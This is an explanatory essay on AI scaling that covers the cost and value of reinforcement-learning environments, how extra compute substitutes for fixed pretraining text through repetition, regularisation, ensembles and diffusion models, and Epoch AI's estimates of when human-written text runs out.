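The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the first widely studied model of this kind, in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model and trained it on mathematics, programming and other questions with answers that simple rules could check. One version, trained without worked examples, still learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning improved the pre-trained model a good deal, but it added compute as well as tasks, so R1 does not separate the effects of the two.

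Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, used R1 to estimate how many tasks larger runs would need. They have a commercial interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They estimate that R1 was trained with about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about five minutes each, or about six years of continuous work in total. If training used each task in the same way, a run with a thousand times the compute, comparable to pre-training a frontier model at the time, would need tasks amounting to about 6,000 years of human work. Allowing for uncertainty, they think 10,000 years is the right order of magnitude, and they compare it with the work that went into Windows Server 2008.

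The estimate is proportional to the number of problems, and 600,000 looks too high. DeepSeek's report gives that figure for the worked solutions it collected for a separate, supervised stage, and one problem can have many solutions. If R1's reinforcement learning used a tenth as many problems, the estimate would fall to 600 years. It would fall again if developers made more attempts at each task. On the other hand, the estimate assumes work day and night, so 6,000 years is equivalent to about 26,000 ordinary working years.

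The original estimate of six thousand continuous years is about 53 million hours, or 6.6 million tasks of eight hours each. Barber and Denain report prices of 200 to 2,000 dollars for most tasks, so the total would be between 1.3 and 13 billion dollars, which is expensive but affordable. Finding enough people to write 6.6 million good tasks would be harder than paying for them.

DeepSeek avoided much of that labour with DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, by having models build well over a thousand environments for general tool use. For each one, a model gathered information on a subject such as travel, stored it in a small database and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a task that was hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip within a long list of constraints, and a program to check the answer. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that a model solved at least once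 in many attempts.

In the company's report, reinforcement learning on the generated tasks alone improved scores on outside tests of tool use. An earlier version, whose agent training covered only coding and web search, showed no improvement on the same tests. The new ability therefore came from training on a new kind of task rather than from more training on the old kinds. However, the two versions did not have matched compute budgets, so the comparison gives no compute multiplier for the new environments. It also covers only a single step from two kinds of agent task to many, so it cannot show whether the next thousand environments would help as much as the first.

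### Smooth curves and single examples

Other experiments seem to leave less room for the tasks. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models for far longer than most academic groups can afford and found that scores follow a smooth S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, $A$ is the level where the score flattens out, $C_{mid}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, for example, reaching 90 percent of the gain takes nine times $C_{mid}$. The team could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest fairly well. Many changes to the training method affected only how fast the score approached $A$, though some changed $A$ itself.

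Tasks could matter a great deal to the results of reinforcement learning even if returns to compute are smooth. The main experiments used a fixed collection of mathematics problems and measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection, so the curve predicts only what more compute does with those tasks. The score on that curve stays below a ceiling, $A$, however much compute the developer adds. A wider collection could raise the ceiling or improve abilities that the test does not measure.

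In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family repeatedly on a single problem. Its scores on standard mathematics tests rose sharply, to about the level it reached when trained on more than a thousand problems. This suggests that the number of tasks doesn't matter much in itself.

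Wang and colleagues showed in a later version of the paper that part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the expected format. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) suggested that the result may also depend on the model. Qwen models improved considerably at mathematics even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers, but the same training helped Llama and OLMo models little. The Qwen models had apparently learned useful habits in pre-training, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, and almost any reinforcement learning made them use those habits more often. Training on a single problem can have the same effect. These findings are a good reason to distrust claims about new mathematics datasets that rest on results from Qwen models, but we can infer little from them about tasks for which a model has no such habits.

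Yue and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given many attempts.

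An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the original model solves each of ten problems 10 percent of the time. After training it solves eight of them 90 percent of the time and the other two never:

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 72% |
| 64 attempts | 99.9% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model much more reliable and slightly narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If they are right, pre-training limits progress, and new environments do not extend what the model can do.

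Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) disputed this in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. On some tasks, the trained model found answers that the original model did not find in any of its attempts. The largest gains came where the original model was weakest. The training was longer and more varied than in most earlier work, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each difference.

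The distinction between drawing out an ability and creating one also matters less for long tasks. If a model chooses correctly half of the time at each step of a 20-step job, it will finish the whole job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95 percent per step, it will finish 36 percent of the time. No single step is new to the model, but a user would reasonably say that it has learned to do the job. The original model would also succeed with enough attempts, but generating and checking a million attempts at every job would be impractical.

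Results in mathematics have since made the strong reading of Yue and colleagues harder to defend. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate from August 2026, Patel and Greenblatt both accepted that models make new discoveries in mathematics, including counterexamples to well-known conjectures. Patel thinks progress can come rapidly once a subject's results can be checked reliably. He adds that models have not yet founded a new branch of mathematics, which is harder to turn into a task that can be graded.

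### The price of a good task

Building environments has become an industry, and prices vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, a simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, while a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost around $300,000. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy costs $1,000 per task, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. Exclusive access costs a developer four or five times as much.

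Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on compute to train a model on each task. This assumes the model trains on the task five times, making 64 attempts each time, and that each attempt uses half a million tokens and costs $7.50. If the estimate is right, a bad task wastes this compute as well as its purchase price. Including compute, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The model therefore needs to learn only about 1.7 times as much from the $2,000 task to make it equally good value.

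Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, draw this conclusion for task-building in general. With a fixed budget, a developer can have engineers make a few tasks by hand or have a program generate many similar ones with less informative grades. Cheap tasks made sense while training on them was also cheap. Greenblatt agreed with the argument's direction but thought it overstated near-term spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. His estimate was lower, at $10 to $1,000 of compute per hard software task, mainly because he assumed much cheaper attempts. At $10 of compute per task, a $2,000 task would have to be almost ten times as useful as a $200 one to justify its price.

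Quality control seems to limit supply more than money does. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. For example, contractors may secretly use a language model to write the tasks. A researcher at one developer complained that many companies produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. These views come from people who sell or buy environments, but they match the arithmetic above, since a developer with expensive chips has little use for large numbers of poor tasks.

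Most of the money still goes to compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At that rate, a full year of compute and infrastructure would cost about 18 times the $1 billion discussed for environments. This ratio compares a plan with an actual expense, and much of that expense goes on serving customers, so spending on environments would be larger relative to training compute alone.

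Similarly, Barber and Denain expected OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development to reach about $19 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 figure. Greenblatt guessed in the August debate that developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Anthropic's plan to spend up to $567 billion on compute, which Forlini (2026) reports from the filing, suggests that compute will keep growing quickly.

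Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about what these ratios imply. Patel had cited Google's interest in Mechanize as a sign of how much developers value expert data. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes talks about licensing some of the company's technology and hiring some of its staff. Greenblatt answered that if spending shows what matters, then compute matters far more. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5 percent of it.

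Both arguments are correct, but about different quantities. A developer who divides a budget well will make the last dollar spent on compute, $X$, help as much as the last dollar spent on tasks, $Y$. If $f$ is the capability of the resulting model, that means

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial Y}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{X\,\partial f/\partial X}{Y\,\partial f/\partial Y} = \frac{X}{Y}$$

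With a ratio of 20 to 1, spending one percent more on compute improves the model 20 times as much as spending one percent more on tasks. This supports Greenblatt's view for small changes in spending, but it does not show what would happen if the developer had no tasks at all, which was Patel's point. The calculation also assumes that developers can buy as many good tasks as they want at the going price. If good tasks are scarce, as people in the industry report, developers would spend more on them if they could, and the ratio understates what the tasks are worth.

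### Progress above the trend

If a lack of good environments has been holding back reinforcement learning, a large increase in their number and quality might suddenly speed up AI progress. Barnett and colleagues expect something like this. Before GPT-3, they write, developers trained a model on general text and then adjusted it for each job. GPT-3 could do many jobs without adjustment because it had trained on so much varied text. They think reinforcement learning in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, with models training on a narrow range of tasks and coping poorly with others. They expect training in thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

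Barnett and colleagues propose replication training as a way to produce environments in large numbers. A developer gives the model a detailed description of an existing program and asks it to write one that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs and compares the results. The method draws on the large supply of existing software, as pre-training draws on existing writing. Reproducing a 10,000-line program also takes patience and care that models lacked at the time. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of a program. They don't expect replication training to teach models to manage people or make open-ended plans.

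Greenblatt accepts much of this but doubts that progress will jump. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), he thought a shortage of useful environments was limiting reinforcement learning, and he called this shortage a type of data constraint. He guessed that developers already had enough compute for about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI used for o3. He also expected the supply of environments to catch up fairly soon.

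Later that year he argued that the catching up was already part of the trend. Much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 probably came from developers acquiring better environments, so a forecaster who extends the trend from those years is assuming that environments will keep improving. In his account, every steady trend in AI consists of advances that looked like breakthroughs to the people working on them. Progress would rise above the trend only if the next improvement in environments were unusually large, and it would fall below the trend if environments didn't improve at all.

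Someone might object that developers had increased the compute for reinforcement learning but had not yet made a serious effort on the tasks. Greenblatt answers that moving people to work on environments takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful. He allows that environments could be a much better use of their time, but saw no good public evidence for it. He also estimates that a gain equivalent to four times as much effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress, so even an excellent new set of environments might be hard to notice in the trend.

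This is a persuasive argument against adding a bonus for environments to a forecast, but it relies on an improvement that may not last. Spending on environments has recently grown from very little to perhaps a twentieth of spending on compute. It can double about four more times, relative to compute, before the two are equal. If a trend includes the early part of that rise, some of its slope may come from spending growth that cannot go on for long. Once that growth ends, continued progress would have to come from making better tasks for the same money.

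In the August debate, Greenblatt said that environments were much better than in 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and were using a great deal of AI labour to build them. He guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert-written data would make little difference to AI research. He proposed a test in which one group would train a model with the best current methods and hardly any human experts, while another would use 2024 methods and a huge number of experts. He expects the first group to do quite well.

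He would even call the improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb algorithmic, since researchers achieved it by studying data on their chips, without paying experts to write any. By that reasoning, environments are separate from compute but not from research. The label affects how a forecaster should extend the trend. The supply of better tasks depends on hiring and managing people if the tasks come from paid experts, but it may grow along with the models if they come from know-how and AI labour.

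Patel still gave more credit to the experts. By his estimate, developers have spent tens of billions of dollars on an industry that turns professional judgement into training data, and he doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 a good programmer without it. He expects the same problem with running a chip factory or persuading Congress to pass a law, since almost no good environments exist for these tasks. Greenblatt replied that a model doesn't need to practise each of these jobs if it has learned how to pick up an unfamiliar one. He estimated that models can already learn as much about a large software project in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years.

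They disagree about how far skills transfer from one kind of practice to another. DeepSeek's comparison is a small piece of evidence for Patel's view, since practice in coding and search did not improve other kinds of tool use. Greenblatt can cite the models' improvement at tasks that are hard to grade, such as writing essays. He finds few such skills that have not improved a good deal since GPT-4. That improvement might also come from pre-training or from environments that developers have not described. Epoch AI notes that too little information about post-training compute is public to estimate a reliable growth trend, so outsiders cannot yet work out how much of the improvement the environments explain.

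Better transfer might not make environments more valuable. Patel raised this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, questioning why developers pay to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, most of the training developers paid for will have been unnecessary. Otherwise, developers will need new environments for each kind of work they want a model to do.

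## What does extra compute buy when the data stays fixed?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on all the text it considers worth using, and then gets 100 times as much compute. The developer can train a larger model on the same text, train on the text several times, or switch to a training method that lets the model learn more from each pass. The Chinchilla formula gives a first estimate of how much increasing the model's size would help on its own.

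### A larger model on the same text

Hoffmann and colleagues published constants for their formula, but *Chinchilla Scaling* found that their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. Refitting the formula to 240 of the original training runs gave 1.8172 for $E$, the loss that no model can remove, $482.01/N^{0.3478}$ for the size term, and $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$ for the data term.

A model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the usual 20 tokens per parameter and takes $6.75 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The penalty for limited size is $482.01/(7.5 \times 10^{11})^{0.3478}$, or 0.0357, and the penalty for limited data is $2085.43/(1.5 \times 10^{13})^{0.3658}$, or 0.0316. Their sum, 0.0673, is the reducible error, the part of the loss that a larger model and more data could still remove.

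If text grows with compute, a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The size penalty is multiplied by $10^{-0.3478} = 0.449$ and the data penalty by $10^{-0.3658} = 0.431$, which leaves a reducible error of 0.0296. If the text stays fixed, all of the compute goes into a model 100 times larger. The size penalty falls to 0.0072, but the data penalty stays at 0.0316, for a total of 0.0388.

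To convert that into compute, let parameters and tokens both grow by a factor $k$ and solve

$$0.0357\,k^{-0.3478} + 0.0316\,k^{-0.3658} = 0.0388$$

The answer is $k = 4.7$. Compute grows as $k^2$, so balanced growth would reach the same error with about 22 times the compute.

| Compute | Data | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible error | Balanced growth needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 trillion tokens | 0.0357 | 0.0316 | 0.0673 | 1× |
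| 100× | Grows tenfold | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0296 | 100× |
| 100× | Fixed | 0.0072 | 0.0316 | 0.0388 | 22× |
| 1,000× | Fixed | 0.0032 | 0.0316 | 0.0348 | 40× |
| Unlimited | Fixed | 0 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 70× |

On these numbers, a shortage of data would slow progress well before stopping it. The first hundredfold increase in compute brings a substantial gain. The next tenfold increase less than doubles that gain, and no amount of compute after that can double it again.

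The figure of 22 depends heavily on the constants. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, including a data exponent of 0.285, the same hundredfold increase would be worth about 8 times, and unlimited compute about 16. The refitted constants describe the training runs better, so 22 is the better estimate, but the estimates from both sets are extrapolations from models with at most 16 billion parameters.

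Even 22 is probably too high. With the data fixed, the larger model would have 75 trillion parameters and only 0.2 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* excluded five runs from its main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula described them badly. Their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute.

The formula's flaw is that it adds the two penalties as if they were unrelated. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law in which model size and data interact. When both laws were fitted to only part of one large grid of runs, the interacting law's error on the most distant predictions was about one-sixth as large. When they were fitted to the whole grid, the two laws were about equally accurate on those predictions.

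### Repeating the text

The example so far assumes that the model sees each token once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what further passes are worth by training over 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data $D'$, the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect:

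$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant, estimated at 15.4. For small $R$ the formula reduces to $U(1+R)$, so a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. For large $R$ it levels off at 16.4 times the size of the original dataset.

| Passes | Worth in fresh copies of the dataset | Value of the last pass |
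|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.62 | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |

The finding people usually quote is that making about four passes over the same data does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion unique tokens. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks did not drop significantly until after about four passes.

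Muennighoff and colleagues also corrected how the formula treats model size. In the original, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training text has a billion tokens or just one, which can't be right. They therefore applied the same kind of discount to parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. A model of any size then counts as having at most 6.3 times that number of parameters.

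With both discounts in place, the developer can divide the hundredfold increase between a larger model and more passes. The best division in the example is a model about 7.7 times larger that makes 13 passes. The model counts as 4.8 times larger, and the 13 passes count as 9.3 fresh copies of the text. The reducible error is then

$$0.0357 \times 4.8^{-0.3478} + 0.0316 \times 9.3^{-0.3658} = 0.0346$$

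When the fixed data is repeated, a hundredfold increase in compute is equivalent to about a 42-fold increase with data and model size growing together. (Using the constants that Muennighoff's team fitted to its own kind of web text gives 43.) Without repetition, the same corrected formula makes the hundredfold increase equivalent to only about a 5-fold balanced increase, because most of the added parameters are wasted. With repetition and unlimited compute, the ceiling is about 90-fold. Repetition therefore recovers much of the improvement lost to the data shortage, at least if the formula holds this far beyond the models it was fitted to.

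### When more passes make the model worse

In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. But real models do get worse after too many passes because they overfit, memorising details of the training text that don't help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and removed most such runs before fitting the formula, because they thought better settings would have prevented the damage.

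Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the formula. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The simplest version of their law counts every repeated token as fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting:

$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

$P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of repeats, and faster when the model is large for its data, because a large model can memorise a small text sooner. This version fits the earlier team's results better than the earlier formula does.

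The two laws also give different advice. For 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, the 2023 formula recommends a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the most detailed version of the new law recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

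Later measurements are also less favourable to repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) gave each model size its own set of runs on fresh data, so they could measure the value of a repeat directly. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh text. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when total training came to 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that drop takes about 25 passes.

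For a fixed 500 million tokens, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, using roughly 40 times the compute of the best single pass over the same text. Within the range they tested, any further compute made the model worse, whether it went into a larger model or more passes. Muennighoff's team had found that, with 100 million tokens, models improved up to about 7,000 times the compute of a single-pass run.

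The two experiments differed in several ways, and weight decay is one likely cause of the gap. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual strength reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

The best plan in the worked example, 13 passes with 2.6 unique tokens per parameter, looks too optimistic for an ordinary training method. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, models with about that much text per parameter did best after four to seven passes. How far extra compute can replace data depends on the training method, and developers had little reason to tune their methods for scarce text when text was plentiful.

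### Heavier regularisation and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They measured improvement by data efficiency, which is how many times as much data the standard method would need to match the new one. Their standard method already repeats the data and uses larger models, with both the repetition and the model size tuned for the best result.

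On 200 million tokens of web text, the standard training method soon reached its limit, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Tuning the weight decay for each model size kept the loss falling as the models grew. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text.

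Ensembling helped more. The team trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and data order, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined this way, did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a text contains many useful patterns and each model happens to learn only some of them.

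Running eight models instead of one would take eight times as much compute per answer, but distillation avoids most of that increase. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mix of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

The method spread quickly. In *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest run by the research company Q Labs, entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute. Q Labs (2026) reports that by March 2026, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, then found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save a copy of the model at the end of each. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the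 copy before it. They use a small set of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the final average.

| Method | Data efficiency | Unique tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1× | 200 million | One of 1.4 billion parameters |
| The same, extrapolated | 2.3× | 200 million | One of unlimited size |
| With an ensemble | 3.75× | 200 million | Five of 1.4 billion |
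| The same, extrapolated | 5.2× | 200 million | Unlimited size and number |
| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 10× | 100 million | 18 billion parameters in total |
| Saved copies, 256 passes (Mandal and colleagues) | 12× | 100 million | 1.8 billion parameters each |
| Saved copies, 960 passes | 12.9× | 100 million | 1.8 billion parameters each |

The contest results and Kim's use different baselines, so 12.9 is not simply two and a half times better than 5.2.

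In the worked example, balanced growth with 100 times the compute needs ten times the tokens, so a tenfold gain in data efficiency would eliminate the shortage if it carried over to 15 trillion tokens. There is some evidence that it might. Kim's team repeated its experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found an advantage of about the same size each time. But 15 trillion tokens is more than 9,000 times the largest of those datasets, and 150,000 times the dataset in the contest.

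The compute required is a bigger obstacle. Training 1.8-billion-parameter models for a total of 256 passes over 100 million tokens takes about $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A single pass over the same text, with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter, takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$, so the tenfold gain uses roughly 90,000 times as much compute. Kim's single model with heavy weight decay made only eight passes but still used over 1,000 times the compute of a single-pass run at that ratio. A hundredfold increase in compute would allow only a mild version of these methods. The gains also shrink quickly. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data efficiency in *q0* only from 12 to 12.9.

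These methods may be more useful when the good data is a small, specialised collection. Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2. The team calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain came from ordinary tuning. Smaller batches raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 before any repetition or ensembling, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. With equal tuning, the gain might have been much smaller.

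### Diffusion models

Another way to use extra compute on fixed data is to change the training task. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so a second pass over the same text repeats the same predictions. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and each pass hides different ones, so repeated text effectively gives it new prediction tasks.

For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Fitting the 2023 formula to the results gave an $R^{*}$ of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary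 ones. The figure for ordinary models is twice what Muennighoff's team found, another sign that $R^{*}$ depends on the experiment.

The ordinary models in this comparison used the usual weak weight decay, which Kim's team later found to be far from the best setting for repeated data, so better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap. Prabhudesai's team also got ordinary models close to the diffusion result by training them to predict the text in 16 different orders, so the variety of prediction tasks seems to matter more than the type of model.

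Diffusion models learn slowly at first, and the team estimated how much compute they need before they overtake ordinary ones. The threshold grows with the unique data as

$$C_{crit} \propto U^{2.174}$$

For 100 million tokens, diffusion starts to help at about $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Extending the curve to 15 trillion tokens gives about $8 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute at the start of the worked example. Such a long extrapolation deserves little trust, but it gives no reason to expect diffusion to help a frontier developer whose compute has grown a hundredfold.

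Versions of the same idea that use less compute bring smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input while training an ordinary model to predict the next token. They estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass. This removed most of the damage from overfitting with 16 passes, but made the model slightly worse with four or fewer.

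### From prediction error to ability

All of these calculations concern loss on text like the training data, and the formula has no term for what a developer wants, such as the ability to write software or answer medical questions. In the worked example, the total loss after a hundredfold increase is 1.847 if data grows and 1.856 if it doesn't, a difference of half a percent. That difference could be unnoticeable in use, or it could come mostly from rare facts and difficult reasoning steps that the model would have seen more often in a larger dataset. Loss averaged over all tokens can't distinguish these cases.

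Loss tracks performance on simple tests fairly well in the experiments on scarce data. Kim's best ensemble beat the best standard model by an average of 9 percent on three easy benchmarks, and the team chose its methods before looking at those benchmarks. In *q0*, the gain in data efficiency was 16-fold measured by average accuracy on the same three benchmarks and 12.9-fold measured by loss. But the accuracies in *q0* are noisy. The final ensemble scored 66.0 percent and the baseline 64.4, with a standard error of about one point on each test.

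The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text, which a single formula doesn't capture. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code was well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. They suggest that repetition stops helping sooner when text is predictable. If so, it may work worst for code, and coding is one of the abilities developers care about most. Mixing sources can help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that they could replace up to half of a model's ordinary text with Python code without lowering its scores on language tasks, which doubles the data available before anything has to repeat.

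The largest omission is post-training. A developer with no new text could put much of the hundredfold increase in compute into reinforcement learning, which needs good tasks rather than new text. The Chinchilla formula covers none of that compute, and it can't be used to predict whether a slightly worse pre-trained model would end up much worse after reinforcement learning or catch up completely. To find out, someone would have to pre-train two models with equal compute, one on fresh text and one on repeated text, give both the same post-training, and compare them on difficult tasks. The experiments on repeated data stopped before post-training, and most compared only loss and scores on short multiple-choice tests.

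## Is human-written text running out, and has progress slowed?

The value of repeated text matters to a frontier developer only once new text is nearly used up. The best-known estimate of when that will happen comes from a group at Epoch AI, who first published it in 2022 and rewrote much of it in 2024. Their estimate of when good text will run out moved by about four years between the two versions, mostly because they changed what they counted as usable.

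### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) separately estimated the supply of high-quality text, which they defined as text that had passed a human filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or upvotes on Reddit. They estimated how much text exists in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set, and arrived at a total of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The largest training sets in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words and were doubling every 16 months, so they would need all of that text after a little over two more doublings. The researchers expected this to happen before 2026.

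Their estimate for text of any quality was much less precise. Five methods, based on figures such as the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl, gave a range of 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, which would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. The team thought a single rich company could very likely get 100 trillion words. Reaching 10 quadrillion would mean recording the world's phone calls, text messages and video meetings.

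The revision, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), replaced the two stocks with a single effective stock of public text:

$$S = W \times q \times r$$

$W$ is the amount of raw text on web pages that search engines can find, $q$ is the share good enough to train on, and $r$ is how many times as much new text it would take to match several passes over that share. The result was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

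Epoch AI's summary, *Will we run out of data?*, attributes most of the increase to two findings. The first is that carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, which multiplied the old estimate of 10 trillion high-quality tokens by five. This finding fits the DataComp-LM experiment, in which adding books and Wikipedia lowered a model's score. The second finding, from Muennighoff's experiments on repeating data, multiplied the estimate by another two to five, for a total of 100 to 250 trillion tokens.

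With $r$ between 2 and 5, the 300 trillion therefore corresponds to 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens, each read several times. The upper value of $r$ now looks too high, since by Chai and Xiong's later measurements, five passes at 20 tokens per parameter are worth only about three copies. Epoch AI's page still showed the 2024 figures in May 2026.

### From a stock to a date

To estimate when human-written text will run out, Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of the largest training set in two ways and gave them equal weight. One projection continues the past growth of datasets. The other applies the Chinchilla ratio to a forecast of training compute. In the median case, the largest training set would match the supply of text in 2028, with a training run of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP on 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

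The range of dates for running out of text spans only six years, even though the stock could be 100 trillion tokens or ten times that, because the need for text grows so quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year, so a stock ten times larger lasts only about three years longer.

The date depends more on how developers train their models. Many train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, a practice Epoch AI calls overtraining. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of 10, and the 8-billion version by nearly 100. Fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, takes $\sqrt{5}$ times as much text for the same compute and brings the date forward to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining would have brought it forward to 2025, but developers did not go that far with their largest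 models, where every extra token is expensive.

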